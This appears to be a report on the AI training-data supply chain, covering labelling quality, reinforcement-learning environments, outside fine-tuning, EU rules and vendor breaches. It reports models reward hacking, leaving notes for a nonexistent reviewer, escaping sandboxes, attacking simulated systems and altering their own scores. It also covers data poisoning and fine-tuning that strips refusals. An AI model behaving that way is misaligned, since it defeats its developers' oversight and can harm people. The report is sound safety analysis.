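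Kappa is one of 22 published agreement scores, many mathematically equivalent, and researchers have not settled which to use or how high a score is high enough. None of these scores measures whether the labels are correct. Several of the researchers interviewed knew this but pursued high agreement anyway, because reviewers of scientific papers expect it. One team labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts raised its agreement by labelling longer passages. As a result, it counted a repeated insinuation once instead of three times, although repetition is part of what sways a jury.

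More layers of reviewers help with slips and laziness, but a reviewer who works from the same instructions as the raters will probably accept the same mistake. A reviewer with different knowledge, such as a pharmacist reading the ibuprofen answers, is more likely to find it. Most of the researchers, however, said that a lack of time or money had kept them from using experts regularly.

Some cheap checks are rarely used. For example, a team can ask the same person to rate the same item again some weeks later. Seeing whether the answer changes helps separate real differences of opinion from random error. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report doing this.

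### Errors in the instructions

Harvey and colleagues sort labelling problems by cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. Applied to the ibuprofen question, their five causes look like this, with the probable response of the standard checks:

| Cause | In the ibuprofen example | Would the standard checks notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater skips the line with the warning | Usually, because other raters or a test item give a different answer |
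| Ambiguity | The instructions do not rank tone against safety | Often, as low agreement, unless everyone guesses the same way |
| Impossibility | The user did not name her tablets, so no rater can tell how serious the risk is | Often, as low agreement |
| Subjectivity | Raters differ on how cautious good advice should be | As low agreement, even though nobody has made a mistake |
| Identity | A rater lets a chatbot choose, although the laboratory wanted a person's preference | Seldom, because the choice may look sensible |

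Low agreement among labellers can have several causes, but managers often blame carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many labellers' work and refusing to pay them. If the instructions caused the disagreement, this could not have improved the data. Such penalties also give workers a good reason to guess what others will answer instead of reporting that a question makes no sense.

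Gao and colleagues argue that disagreement often points to something the designers missed, particularly where a task depends on social context. They worked with journalists and activists who labelled news about violence against women and met in workshops in several languages to discuss the categories and revise the process as they went. The group still had to settle on shared labels, which the researchers call a "tactical consensus". This method is slow, and the participants already knew the subject well. A vendor with hundreds of contractors on hourly pay could hardly copy it in full, but a laboratory could pay a few of them to question the instructions before the main job starts. Confidentiality would limit how widely it could do this, since the instructions reveal what the laboratory is working on.

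Deliberate sabotage is even harder to catch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, roughly fixed number of malicious documents could plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model regardless of its size. Anthropic notes that the experiments used simple, low-stakes vulnerabilities. A vendor's contractual promise of 99 per cent accuracy would offer little protection against such an attack, because a saboteur could hide the few bad examples needed in a large and otherwise excellent dataset.

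### Workers who use chatbots

Vendors sell human judgement, and all the large ones forbid contractors to use AI to produce it. Many contractors use it anyway. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, who had experience with or opinions on paying online workers to write free text. Forty-four per cent said they had seen signs of chatbot use in their data. This figure does not show how much of the text came from chatbots, and the survey covers academic projects rather than purchases by AI laboratories.

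The most common ways of detecting workers' use of AI were a recognisable writing style and suspiciously fast work. Neither is hard to evade. 凤凰网 describes a retail expert at Mercor whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. Her time allowance for each request fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the time-tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they would fail it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it rewrite anything that did. The finished task would have passed a style check, and a short completion time would have looked like the efficiency her managers demanded.

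A task written with a model's undisclosed help may still be a good one. If the aim was to find a request that models fail at, a request devised with a model's help is not obviously worse. Laboratories themselves train on model output that they have selected. Undisclosed use is more serious when the buyer is paying for human opinion. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers about ibuprofen is better submits the chatbot's preference labelled as a person's. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their agreement score will rise, and the data will look more reliable on a standard check that should have caught the problem.

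Vendors usually explain the ban by saying that models get worse when they train on other models' output, an effect researchers call model collapse. Employees of data companies described filtering out AI-written material as a constant battle. The retail expert's case suggests that vendors are partly responsible for this problem, because the temptation to use AI grew each time they cut the hours.

### How laboratories buy training environments

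A model learns what people prefer from their ratings. In a reinforcement learning environment, an automatic score replaces those ratings, so whoever writes the scoring rules decides what the model learns to do.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They use "environment" to mean the simulated setting and the actions available in it, such as running code or clicking buttons. A "task" adds a written objective and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each attempt. One copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. One task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference answer.

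A purchase often starts with a skill that the laboratory wants to improve. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of slide-making. The laboratory asks a vendor for a working copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in. The vendor builds the copy and hires management consultants or designers to test it for faults and write a rubric for a good presentation. For coding tasks, vendors buy a company's old code and the record of its bugs and repairs. The model gets the code as it stood before a repair and has to fix the bug.

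Simulating office work takes more invention. Mercor hires teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers to act out a business, which the company calls "world-building". They get email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and produce a hundred or more documents about an imaginary situation, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. One worker remembered doing this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row. Another team then uses the documents to write tasks that existing models fail, along with the rubrics and ideal answers.

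The price of a training environment depends on how detailed it is. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though rare ones cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

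Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment as for one they share with other buyers. Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises ready-made environments that a laboratory can license and receive within weeks, and ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese laboratories. When several developers train on the same product, an error in its scoring can affect all their models, and a laboratory that fixes its own copy leaves the error in the others. Scale promises on a sales page to keep its training products separate from the test sets of its public benchmarks. A model that has trained on a test will score misleadingly well on it, and a laboratory might then overestimate how well the model handles new tasks.

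Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to avoid vendors' margins and partly to keep their plans secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that this had increased substantially. But laboratories still pay vendors, largely because vendors can find hundreds of specialists quickly. Several interviewees called quality control the hardest part of growing. One researcher asked how a buyer can make sure contractors are "not just using LLMs", and described motivating them and checking their work as "the grunt work". Another said many copied websites were hastily generated with AI, full of bugs and useless for training.

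### How a faulty score teaches bad behaviour

The score is the only information the training software has about what the task's author wanted, so the software reinforces whatever scores well. If an attempt gets full marks by cheating, which is called reward hacking, training reinforces the cheating just as it would reinforce an honest solution.

Bug repair is a simple example. A vendor takes a company's code from just before a programmer fixed a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model has fixed it too. If the vendor forgets to remove the later history from the files, the model can look up the programmer's fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so the model learns to search for the answer instead of working it out. The laboratory sees the score rise whether the model is copying fixes or writing its own.

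Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of a training environment is resistance to cheating by models. Achieving this resistance takes many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain note that it remains a top priority even though models have become less prone to cheating over the past year.

Buyers also commonly check a task's difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because there are no better and worse attempts to compare. Buyers therefore look for tasks with a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A broken task that nobody can solve honestly can still pass this check. If the model fools the grader once in 50 tries, the success rate makes the task look hard but solvable, which is what buyers want. A vendor can guard against this by asking an expert to solve the task without seeing the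 answer (a "blind solve"), and by having someone read the successful attempts. Both take expert time, which is the scarcest resource for a fast-growing vendor.

Anthropic found reward hacking in February 2026 while training its Mythos Preview model. Some environments had mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, and the model began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments.

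### Anthropic's freeze and review in 2026

By then Anthropic automatically reviewed every environment before and during training runs, and people decided what to do about the ones the review flagged. In the spring, the company was adding environments faster than it could vet them, and faults accumulated faster than staff could repair them. Anthropic also discovered that several configuration mistakes had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company tries hard to avoid this, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is really doing.

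In April Anthropic imposed a freeze of roughly a month on all changes to the environments it used in real training runs. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of these environments for defects, including reward hacking, tasks that did not work and incorrect settings. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a rebuilt review before it could enter another training run. All environments and their scores must now meet a common specification, with technical barriers against accidental training on the chain of thought.

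After the July disclosures that its models had reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic separately paused its higher-risk environments for unreleased models. The pause lasted several weeks. The company built a training version of the classifier it had introduced for tests, and tried to design it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By August 31, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until the classifier was improved. Anthropic did not say how many environments were in either group or which skills were involved.

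Anthropic also doesn't say which of the defective or paused environments it had bought. It mentions "environment owners" who had time during the freeze to fix what they had built. That sounds like employees, although an employee might also be responsible for a vendor's product. Readers therefore can't compare the quality of bought and in-house environments, which would be the most useful information for deciding where to add oversight. Anthropic does appear to have reviewed everything in use, whatever its origin. The review covers what a task would teach a model, which makes it a safety review, unlike a check for careless labelling.

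The 10 per cent figure covers only the defects that Anthropic found, and its own account gives two reasons to think that others remained. The automatic detectors missed some faults. They flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. More reviewers would not have helped much if they were equally inclined to dismiss them.

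To learn what such defects could do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that its own models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations where another model supplied the results of its actions. The trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. It would also alter its own score and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training misbehaved far less, and so did several models that Anthropic had released.

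This is good evidence that defective environments can cause serious misbehaviour, because the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training. But Anthropic chose 80 environments that it knew to be bad, whereas only a minority are defective in a normal training run. The experiment cannot show how many defective environments it takes to change a model's behaviour.

It is also weak evidence about the real incidents. Anthropic suspected in August that flawed environments had contributed to them. In a later assessment, it searched its training for the source of one fault, the tendency of its Mythos 5 model to explain away signs that it was on the real internet, and found no single cause. The tendency did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic has nonetheless renewed its effort to repair or remove environments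 that encourage bad behaviour. Its tests before release had not detected misconduct this severe, so a laboratory cannot rely on later tests to catch bad behaviour that a model learned from a faulty environment.

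## Fine-tuning by outside firms

A laboratory tests its model before release, but other firms often train that model further. Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot that sorts claims letters and drafts replies in the company's style. The insurer gathers 100 old letters with good replies and fine-tunes the laboratory's model on them. The training changes the model's weights, so the insurer now has a model that the laboratory has never tested.

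### Who holds the weights, sees the data and tests the result

Sometimes outsiders only write the examples. Employees then run the training, and the finished model goes through the laboratory's usual tests.

The insurer wants its own model, so it might use a hosted fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. The insurer uploads its letters, the service trains a customised version, and the insurer's staff use it over the internet without receiving the weights. OpenAI runs such a service for its own models. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) run others that include models from outside developers. A developer whose model is on a cloud service may never see the training data, and AWS promises customers that it never shares their data with model providers.

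The insurer could also download a model with public weights and train it on its own computers. No outside company could then inspect the training or stop it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who tests the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors write examples for a laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory, the vendor and its contractors | The laboratory |
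| A firm uses a hosted service | The developer or the cloud company | The firm, and the service's automated checks | The service, for general harms; the firm, for its own use |
| A firm trains a model with public weights | The firm, and anyone else who downloads the original | The firm | The firm, if it chooses to |

### Checks in a hosted service

The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service first decides which customers may train models, and OpenAI now bases this decision on past use. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027, and eight days later it will shut down GPT-4.1 along with its tuned versions. OpenAI's notice gives no reason. These rules reduce the number of customers who can fine-tune, but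 they do not require any customer to state what the model is for.

Microsoft adds a control inside the customer's organisation. On its Foundry platform, ordinary users may train a model but only owners may deploy it, so a second person at the insurer would normally have to approve the chatbot. Customers can also create a role with both permissions, which removes that safeguard.

The service may then screen the training file. When Microsoft introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it said it would scan customers' data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training began. If the scan finds material above a set severity, the job fails. According to its documentation, Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. The insurer's file could fail if a claimant had described an assault in detail, even if the reply was proper.

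After training, the service tests the model itself. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including harassment, propaganda, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any category. The customer learns which categories the model failed and can change the data and try again. No category is specifically for weapons or hacking, although the one for illegal acts is broad enough to include both. The categories cover what a model writes, but not whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, which was the failure in OpenAI's July incident.

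OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests as well. The insurer would need to, because a model can pass all 13 categories and still misstate what a policy covers. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a customer who uses reinforcement fine-tuning also supplies the grader that scores the model's answers. A mistake in the grader could teach the model to cheat, as a faulty environment can inside a laboratory.

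Microsoft's service also tests models between training and deployment. If a customer pauses a job halfway, Microsoft tests the partly trained version before anyone can use it. AWS runs automated tests too, and a job can fail if the model's responses conflict with the terms of the company that made the original model. The customer may still have to pay for the failed job, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

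The last check is monitoring the tuned model while it is in use. Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, has classifiers that examine users' requests and the model's answers, and AWS may apply them to tuned models. AWS says the process is fully automated and that no human reads the messages. When the classifiers flag a possible violation, AWS can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access if the customer does not respond or comply.

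In a newer version of the same page, AWS sets stricter rules for some powerful models. It keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps traffic that its classifiers flag. Automated systems can examine the stored traffic later, which could help them find misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests.

### How harmless training weakens safeguards

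Researchers have found since at least 2023 that harmless training examples can also make a model less safe, so screening a training file for harmful ones does not remove the risk. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, and later work by four other groups, in which training on standard instruction-following datasets made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

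In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples could make its refusals collapse, while its general ability declined only mildly. If this happened to the insurer's chatbot, it would still sort letters about as well as before, so staff who tested only its sorting would not notice the problem.

Earlier researchers often blamed a direct conflict, in which the new training pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the safety training. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's output was to small changes in its weights, and concluded that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the output. They propose that fine-tuning disrupts this pathway, so the model still represents a request as dangerous internally but doesn't refuse it. A small number of safety examples restored the refusals, which fits this explanation,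 since the model could hardly have relearned everything about dangerous requests from so few.

Guo and colleagues also tried two training methods that might prevent the loss. LoRA trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, while ASAM trains the model toward weights where small changes have little effect. Both reduced the early damage but protected less well as fine-tuning increased.

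One hundred examples is a normal amount for a customer to use in fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI's models would not necessarily lose their refusals with that many examples, because developers train their models differently and some safeguards may hold up better than others. But a firm cannot assume that a small, ordinary dataset is safe.

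The problem extends beyond text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a similar loss in language models that process sound.

Narrow training can also change more than refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) spread beyond the task used for fine-tuning. Anthropic saw something similar when it trained a model on 80 faulty environments and the model then attacked simulated outside systems. Such a change would show up in OpenAI's 13 categories only if it affected the kinds of text they cover.

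Given these findings, testing the tuned model is more valuable than scanning the training file. A scan can catch a dataset of openly harmful material, but it would probably find nothing wrong with the insurer's letters, even if training on them weakened the model's refusals.

### The European Commission's one-third line

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not settle who is responsible for compliance after someone else modifies the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify who is responsible in that case.

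Under the guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of harm on a very large scale). The European Commission uses the amount of computation as an indicator of such a change. A firm should normally count as a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

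Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The line is then

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations.

To see how far the insurer is below this, assume the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The insurer's 100 examples average 500 tokens each, and the service goes through them three times, which makes 150,000 tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. The model's size has not changed, so the insurer uses about

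3 × 10^25 × (150,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000) = 3 × 10^17 operations.

That is around 33 million times below the line. With 100,000 letters instead of 100, the insurer would still be 33,000 times below it.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same dataset takes more computation on a larger model. Its draft had used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. For the model in this example, the final threshold is more than 3,000 times the draft threshold. The insurer's job would have fallen far below both.

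If a firm does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. In the example, this oddly gives a firm that knows the true figure a cutoff three times as high as that of a firm that does not. The legal thresholds may also be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating a threshold from 2023, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

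The one-third threshold applies only to firms that act independently of the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later training by the provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. Contractors who write examples for a laboratory therefore do not become providers, however much data they supply.

Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The customer does not control the weights, so the Commission could conclude that the developer made the modification and is still responsible for the model.

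A firm that crossed the threshold would have to document its own changes and new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to notify the Commission and meet the Act's duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission expected few firms to reach the threshold at first and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

### The argument over lighter checks

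The Commission set the threshold high on purpose, arguing in its *General FAQ* that the great majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Most fine-tuned models do limited harm if they go wrong. The insurer's chatbot, for example, serves one company, and a hosting service can switch it off. OpenAI also offers fine-tuning only for models released by the end of April 2025, so customers cannot use the service to remove safeguards from its strongest models.

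Strict checks can also stop harmless projects. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer's model for planning data analysis failed OpenAI's safety tests, even though an earlier one trained on the same dataset had passed. A reply said OpenAI had changed its system to prevent this from happening again, which suggests a fault in the tests. The thread covers only one customer's experience, but a small firm might abandon a project after a failure it could not explain.

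Privacy is another reason for caution. The insurer's letters contain medical and financial details, and the people who wrote them did not expect a cloud company's staff to read them. A hosting service that reviewed every file by hand might drive away customers like the insurer.

Critics of the one-third threshold argue that computation is a poor measure of danger. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that some modifications use little computing power but substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) expects compute thresholds in general to become less reliable as fine-tuning and smaller specialised models improve. The experiments on refusals support this criticism, since fine-tuning on 100 examples can remove a safeguard with a tiny fraction of the computation that the Commission considers significant.

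The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, reads the guidelines as making a significant change in the model the main test and the one-third threshold a rule of thumb. On that reading, the Commission could hold a firm responsible for a small modification that made a model much more dangerous. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold, so a firm below it has little reason to expect to be held responsible.

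Responsibility can also become fragmented when many organisations produce a system together, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. In the insurer's case, the developer tested the original model and the hosting service tested for general harms. The insurer might assume that those tests were enough. A claimant in distress might then ask the chatbot about methods of self-harm and get an answer that the original model would have refused to give.

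Cost and privacy are strong arguments against having people read customers' data, but much weaker arguments against testing the tuned model. A service can automatically send the model a fixed set of dangerous requests without opening the customer's file. OpenAI and Microsoft already test tuned models before deployment. If a model fails, work by Guo and colleagues suggests that a few safety examples might repair it. Such a test seems justified for every hosted model, including those far below the Commission's threshold.

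The test is much harder to require for models with public weights. A firm that trains one on its own computers can skip every check, and some of OpenAI's customers will probably turn to such models when its service closes. Some of these models later pass through a company that could test them. In *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, AWS describes a feature for importing models that customers have tuned elsewhere. CERRE argues that cloud and model platforms could be pivotal for monitoring risk, although the AI Act barely provides for them. A platform could test each model when a customer imports it, but it could not test the ones that firms run on their own machines.

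## Vendor access to laboratory systems and secrets

People who rate a chatbot's answers have to see them, and some have to use the model before its public release. A laboratory that buys data therefore shares some of the information it tries hardest to keep from competitors. In March 2026, hackers gained access to the systems of Mercor, which supplies several rival laboratories. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at its vendors had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability.

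### What a vendor receives and how laboratories limit it

Suppose a laboratory hires a vendor to find 200 doctors who will compare medical answers from an unreleased model. The vendor needs the instructions, which reveal what the laboratory wants the model to do better. The doctors need the questions and the model's answers. If their job is to find mistakes by talking to the model, each doctor also needs an account that connects to it. Vendors that write training tasks often need a connection too, because they have to find tasks that current models fail.

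None of these people needs the weights, which stay on the laboratory's computers under much stricter protection. A dishonest doctor can misuse the model through the account but cannot copy it. The instructions and answers can leak much more easily, since anyone who can read them can photograph them.

The laboratory can confine the doctors to a vendor environment, a part of its systems set aside for outside firms. Their accounts give them access to the rating program but not to the staff's messages, code or other projects, so someone who steals a doctor's password sees only what the doctor could see. This does not protect the material inside the environment or the copies the vendor keeps on its own computers.

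Codenames hide the client from workers and from anyone who finds a misplaced task list, but they are little help if a doctor can learn the developer's name by asking the model. A confidentiality agreement gives the vendor grounds to sue a doctor who leaks information, but only after the leak and only if the vendor can identify who was responsible.

Some employers also issue managed devices, which are computers they can lock or erase remotely. An outsourcing firm with its own offices can do this fairly easily, but expert platforms recruit people who work at home for a few hours a week, often on their own computers.

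When contractors finish a job, someone has to close their accounts. This is simple for 200 doctors but difficult for a large platform. If Mercor has 30,000 active contractors and each stays for two months on average, it has to remove about 500 people a day from the right projects. Any account it misses leaves a former contractor with access.

Carelessness can expose secrets despite all these limits, without any hacking. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The reporters could read thousands of pages, including contractors' private email addresses. Scale AI said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing. It probably used link sharing because that is a convenient way to brief thousands of freelancers quickly.

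### The Mercor breach of March 2026

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free code library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained the login details of a LiteLLM maintainer. On March 27 the group used those details to publish two malicious versions of the library, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

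The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM has around 97 million downloads a month, an average of roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of the downloads during the attack would have been of older, safe versions, but the attack still reached a large number of companies.

Mercor confirmed on March 31 that it was among the companies affected, according to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from a law firm investigating claims against Mercor. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company describing itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the breach and that outside forensic specialists were investigating.

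Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples. The samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the gang had obtained the material, but researchers at the security firm Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$.

Press reports often present the gang's claims as established. The table separates them from what the companies had confirmed by late April.

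| Claim | Who made it | How far it was confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Hackers took about four terabytes of data | Lapsus$ | Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims |
| The data includes 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | The hackers and court filings | The published samples cover only a small part of this |
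| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft | The first lawsuit | Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims |
| The hackers obtained details of how clients train their models | Press reports, including one in *Wired* | Meta and OpenAI were investigating |

The last claim matters most to the laboratories. The Next Web lists the material at risk as the criteria for choosing data, the rules for labelling it and the clients' training strategies. It argues that a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it. The method is probably also worth more because a laboratory can replace a leaked dataset in its next training run but will want to keep using a method that works. A leak could also help attackers if it included red-teaming instructions, which show what a laboratory tests for and what it leaves out.

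Mercor's clients reacted differently to the leak. Meta stopped its work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic had made no public comment by April 4, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. Meta may have found it easier to stop because it owns nearly half of Scale AI, a competing supplier. Pausing work keeps new material away from a compromised vendor but doesn't protect material that has already leaked.

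A Hawaii resident filed the first class action on April 1 in federal court in California, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect its contractors' data. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that at least seven such suits had been filed by April 23. The suits allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

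Plaintiffs also say that, before the breach, Mercor passed information from contractors' computers to clients, used interview recordings to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor called the suits speculative and said it complied with the law. No court appears to have ruled yet.

The screenshots came from the software Mercor uses to monitor its contractors. Such software can help a vendor find a worker who is copying confidential instructions, but its screenshots may show the same instructions. A vendor that keeps the screenshots for long holds a second copy of its clients' secrets, usually less protected than the first.

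### Why one vendor can expose several laboratories

Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. By breaking into a vendor they share, a hacker could learn about parts of all four companies' projects without having to breach each company's strong defenses. This makes the vendor a more attractive target than its size would suggest. A laboratory cannot remove this risk by limiting what it sends, because its competitors' material also attracts hackers to the vendor.

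Vendors can reduce the damage from a breach by storing each client's files separately, with different keys. The tools that a vendor's own staff use across projects are harder to separate. A project manager may discuss several clients in the same chat service and report technical faults to the same support desk. The samples from Lapsus$ appeared to come from these tools.

Laboratories could instead spread the work over more vendors, so that each holds less. This makes a breach somewhere more likely. Suppose every vendor has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches are independent. Silva found that Google used at least 15 data-work companies. The chance of at least one breach among 15 vendors is

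1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 0.26, or about 26 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows that a laboratory with many vendors should expect some of them to be breached. In reality, breaches are not independent. The malicious versions of LiteLLM reached thousands of companies on the same day, so a laboratory's vendors could all have been vulnerable at once.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

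Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. The organisations were supposed to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. The claim about cybersecurity may be true, but the source had an interest in making the group look harmless.

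Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendor environments. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no intrusion beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems.

Anthropic's second Risk Report gave more detail in August. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that several people working for its labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used several models outside their assigned work. The access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the access the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or got into the company's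 core networks.

This is very probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the vendor involvement match. But The Next Web does not connect the two, and Bloomberg's forum users may not all have been contractors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that information from the Mercor breach helped the group. If so, a failure at one vendor contributed to a failure at another within weeks, but that link still needs confirmation from Anthropic or Mercor.

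The vendor environment limited the damage, because the contractors could use the models but got no further. Anthropic's monitoring missed the misuse for weeks, and the company learned of it only from a tip. Restricting Mythos Preview to a few carefully chosen large companies did little to prevent this, because a flaw in Anthropic's feedback platforms let people it had never vetted use the same model. They used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

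Those filters were off because of the eleven-month lapse on the human feedback platforms. The same setting had stopped the system from recording suspicious conversations, so anyone reviewing them later would have to go back to the raw transcripts. By then, the roughly 50,000 people on the platforms had produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating fixed answers.

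Anthropic now says that many of the vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out even attackers with basic skills, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of them. The job would have given the attacker both access and good cover, because red teamers have a legitimate reason to ask a model about weapons.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read everything people had written on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

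That is reassuring about most of the workforce, but less so about the red teamers, whose work gave them the best cover for misuse. Staff read only 30 of the red teamers' 378 flagged conversations, or about 8 per cent. If two of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed both about 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic concluded that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely.

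### The October 2026 test of Anthropic's business systems

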